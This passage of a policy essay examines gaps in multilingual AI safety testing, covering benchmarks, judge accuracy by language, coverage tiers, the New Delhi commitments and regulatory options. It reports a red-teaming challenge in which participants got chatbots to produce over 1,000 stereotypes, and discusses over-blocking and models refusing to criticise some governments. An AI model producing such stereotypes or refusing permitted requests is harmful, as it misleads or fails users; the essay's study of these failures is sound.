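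Automation can't yet replace these local writers. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which introduces a Korean safety test, reports that methods such as CultureGuard's adapted only a small fraction of existing tests to the local culture.

Pluralis grew out of work by MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks. The consortium's established safety tests cover English, French and, to a limited extent, Chinese, according to its *Expanding AILuminate*. Its public safety grades cover only English and French. Research is under way in other languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gives the goal for the new test as at least six regions and 11 regional dialects, all in East and South Asia. Even if MLCommons meets that goal, a hospital in Nigeria won't be able to look up how safe a chatbot is in Hausa.

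Employees of Google and Microsoft lead this research. They bring money and expertise, but both companies also sell models that could do poorly on the test, so outsiders need to be able to run it themselves.

In November 2024, the Singapore government agency IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately look for a model's failures. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION to produce stereotypes in regional languages and in English. The Frontier Model Forum puts attendance at more than 350, while *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), says over 50. The two may have counted different parts of the event.

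Participants got the models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes. This count doesn't show how often the models fail in normal use, because participants were trying to cause failures and could choose what to ask. But local people can reveal prejudices that a test writer in California has never heard of, and the organisers planned to turn the results into standard tests.

### Judges and results for each language

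A good set of questions can still give misleading results if the model judge is worse in some languages. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in English and 12% in Telugu. If the judge misses 5% of the harmful answers in English and 20% of those in Telugu, the measured failure rates will be 9.5% and 9.6%, and the gap will seem to have disappeared. (These numbers are invented, but in the joint test by government institutes, the judge's disagreement with human graders did vary considerably by language.)

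The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends checking judges separately in each language and culture before relying on them. It also recommends reporting results by language and type of harm instead of as a single average, along with how often human raters disagreed. Reporting by language would take some developers little extra work. Anthropic, for example, already tests in seven languages and could publish seven results instead of one. Each result would be less certain than the average because it would be based on fewer prompts, so the company would need to include margins of error.

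Results by language should cover over-blocking as well as missed harm. Mukherjee and Mathew suggest comparing a classifier's performance in another language with its performance in English on both:

equity score = the smaller of (lower catch rate ÷ higher catch rate) and (lower false alarm rate ÷ higher false alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts in English and 60% in Swahili, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in English and 8% in Swahili. The ratio between the languages is 0.67 for catches and 0.25 for false flags. The score is the lower of the two, 0.25, where 1 means equal treatment. A company couldn't raise this score just by blocking more Swahili posts.

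The score can exaggerate small differences, since false alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.4% also give 0.25. It also doesn't show which language does worse. Publishing the four underlying rates would avoid both problems. Mukherjee and Mathew also suggest comparing how often users win appeals, which would help show whether an Ethiopian whose post is removed gets as fair a review as a German.

### Coverage tiers

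No developer can test thousands of languages equally thoroughly. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum suggested dividing them into tiers for tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks:

- **Full coverage** for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
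- **Basic coverage** for additional languages.
- **A minimum safety floor** for low-resource languages, together with some targeted research.

The case for tiers is strong because skilled testers are scarce. Someone who grades answers about dangerous pathogens in Amharic needs to know both biology and Amharic. An explicit list would also be better than what developers do now, which is leave out most languages without explaining why.

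But as written, the proposal would mostly formalise the gap. It chooses languages partly by available resources, so the languages that already have the most data would get the best tests. The Forum also doesn't define the floor, specify how many languages belong in each tier or explain when a language should move up. Facebook's country rankings showed that a place on a priority list doesn't guarantee protection.

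A minimum standard would do more if it required a result instead of a level of effort. For example, developers could agree that the failure rate of their safeguards in any widely used language must stay within three percentage points of the English rate. They would need a similar limit on over-blocking, or a company could meet the first requirement by refusing nearly everything in Amharic. The standard would also have to cover the languages people actually use. Otherwise a company could avoid it by dropping a language from its official list while its chatbot kept answering in that language.

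Developers have a better reason to build such a floor for weapons and hacking than for other harms. Attackers can use any language, as the Forum notes, so a weakness in a small language can endanger people anywhere, including in the company's home market. If a chatbot handles a suicidal Hausa speaker badly, the harm is limited to that person and their family. The selection criteria reflect this difference, since they include the presence of attackers but not the needs of vulnerable users.

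Tests of weapons knowledge also have to stay secret, so the public couldn't check whether a company had met the floor. The Forum proposes working with government AI institutes, but many countries don't have one. Researchers launched a network for AI safety in the Global South at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, called it "timely but also late", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

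### The New Delhi commitments

At the same summit, AI companies promised in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments to test their models in more languages. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* (2026) lists eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine of them. Neither list includes xAI or any Chinese developer. The Asia Group's list may be incomplete, because India's technology minister called twelve leaders to the stage.

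The companies made two voluntary commitments. The first is to publish anonymised information about how people use AI, which The Asia Group says is due by the next summit, planned for Switzerland in 2027. The second is to work with governments on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). It leaves companies "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

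The commitment to testing is weak. In the announcement transcribed in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the minister didn't specify a number of languages or a required level of safety, and he didn't provide for oversight. A company could keep the promise by helping to build a Tamil test, even if its models did badly on it and the company changed nothing as a result.

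Companies are expected to report progress through the Hiroshima framework, a set of public reports hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But participation is voluntary, and Brookings concluded that the framework needs stronger checks on what companies report. The next review will use reports submitted by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

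Companies have produced new tests since February, but there is little public evidence that these have made users safer. Researchers at Google and Microsoft helped release Pluralis in July, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* cites its support for MLCommons research in six places. Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) lists better multilingual and multicultural AI as one of five parts of a programme expected to cost $50 billion by the end of the decade. Anthropic announced tests for Indian users with three local organisations, but in September, seven months after signing, it still pooled its safety results across languages.

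Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted by Nolan (2026) in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, said it was a good sign that the summit had produced any promises and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the official outcome left out many risks discussed at the summit, including child safety. An earlier set of promises suggests that enforcement will be a problem. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that several companies that pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had still not done so by the time of the Indian summit.

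The American approach also relies on companies' cooperation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a September 2026 agreement on internal controls and independent audits, with signatories including xAI. The audits could help narrow language gaps if auditors test models in languages other than English.

### Binding rules

Governments can change a company's incentives in several ways. In the earlier model, a company adds a safeguard when its expected saving (N × p × C) exceeds the price (K). A government contract adds another term:

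N × p × C + B > K

B is the profit the company would lose by failing to meet the buyer's conditions. In the invented example of a smaller language, the company expected to save $500,000 from a safeguard that cost $2 million. A contract worth more than $1.5 million in profit would make the safeguard worth its cost, even if no outsider ever noticed a failure.

**Disclosure by language** mainly raises p, because journalists and researchers can see where a product is weak. It can also reveal harm that the company hadn't measured. It costs little, but publicity alone may not be enough, as X's moderator disclosures under the DSA suggest. Regulators could require companies to report failure rates instead of staffing numbers, but they would have to define those rates precisely. Otherwise, companies could choose an easy test and report low failure rates in every language.

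The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, so a Greek speaker still has no legal right to know whether a chatbot is less safe in Greek than in English. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using a European Commission template that covers the languages in it. Developers of the most capable models must also test them and reduce serious risks in the EU, but they don't have to test in particular languages or publish a safety score for each. The Act requires data for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to suit the places where people will use those systems, which could reasonably include the local language.

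**Risk assessments for each market** would make companies look for problems before a scandal. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to consider regional and linguistic differences when they assess risks. A similar rule for AI developers would make them consider whether their crisis advice works in Warsaw as well as in New York. But a company can identify a risk without acting on it, as Facebook did, or leave a product out of its assessment, as X did with Grok. Companies therefore need a deadline for fixing the problems they find, and someone outside the company has to check the assessment.

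**Liability** compensates victims and makes failures more expensive for developers. New EU rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, so people can claim for injuries caused by defective AI without proving that the developer was careless. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, which matters when only the developer knows how its model performs in Greek. A claimant might argue that a product is defective if its safeguards work in English but not in Greek, though no court has yet settled the point. These rules do little for a user in Kenya, or for victims who never sue.

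**Purchasing conditions** could strengthen safeguards in languages that attract few lawsuits or journalists. A health ministry could require safety tests in every language its patients speak before it buys a chatbot. It would also have to require the same protection in the public version, or the developer might improve only the ministry's version. Nolan reports that India is Anthropic's second-largest market, which gives the country considerable leverage. However, *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that India is still working out how to enforce responsible AI at home.

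Disclosure is the best place to start because the other three depend on it. Buyers can't set a sensible requirement, and courts can't easily recognise an unusually bad failure, unless they know what developers achieve in other languages. But publishing a bad score may change little for languages that few rich customers or powerful governments care about, unless a buyer or regulator can act on it.

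### Objections

Detailed tests could burden small developers. Suppose a company tests 20 languages with 500 prompts each and pays three native speakers a dollar apiece to grade every answer. That costs $30,000 for each new version of a model. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a start-up with monthly releases would spend $360,000 a year. Regulators could limit the testing requirement to products with many users, as the DSA does, or place most of it on the company that trained the underlying model. Shared tests would reduce the cost further, since every developer could use the same Swahili prompts and the same validated judge.

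Strict rules could also lead companies to leave a country. GovAI attributed most of the delayed or missing releases it found in Europe to regulation, and a company would give up far less by leaving Malawi than by leaving Germany. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, warned at the Indian summit about relying on foreign suppliers who could withdraw access at any time, though his company benefits when customers share that worry. Countries with small markets can lower the risk by acting together, as EU members do, or by starting with disclosure, which costs companies less than new safeguards. If a company does withdraw, people who speak the country's language elsewhere still face the gap.

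The danger of censorship is harder to deal with. Models already refuse to criticise some restrictive governments more often than permissive ones, and a law on "local safety" could make this worse. So could tests based on local norms, if they treat breaking local law as a failure. A model could then lose marks in Thailand for writing a satirical poem about the king. Parrish and colleagues grade safety separately from cultural appropriateness, so an answer can be rude by local standards without counting as unsafe. But a government could still demand high scores on both.

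Lawmakers could limit binding duties to harms that most legal systems recognise, such as child sexual abuse, fraud and dangerous responses to people in crisis. They could also require companies to publish over-blocking rates and government requests, so that outsiders could see when protection had become censorship. Bhatia and colleagues want independent groups to do the testing, and note that companies offering researchers special access can choose their own evaluators. They also support legal protection for people who test models in good faith. That protection would have to bind governments as well as companies, because a researcher in Cambodia who shows that a chatbot won't criticise the authorities is at greater risk from the police than from OpenAI.
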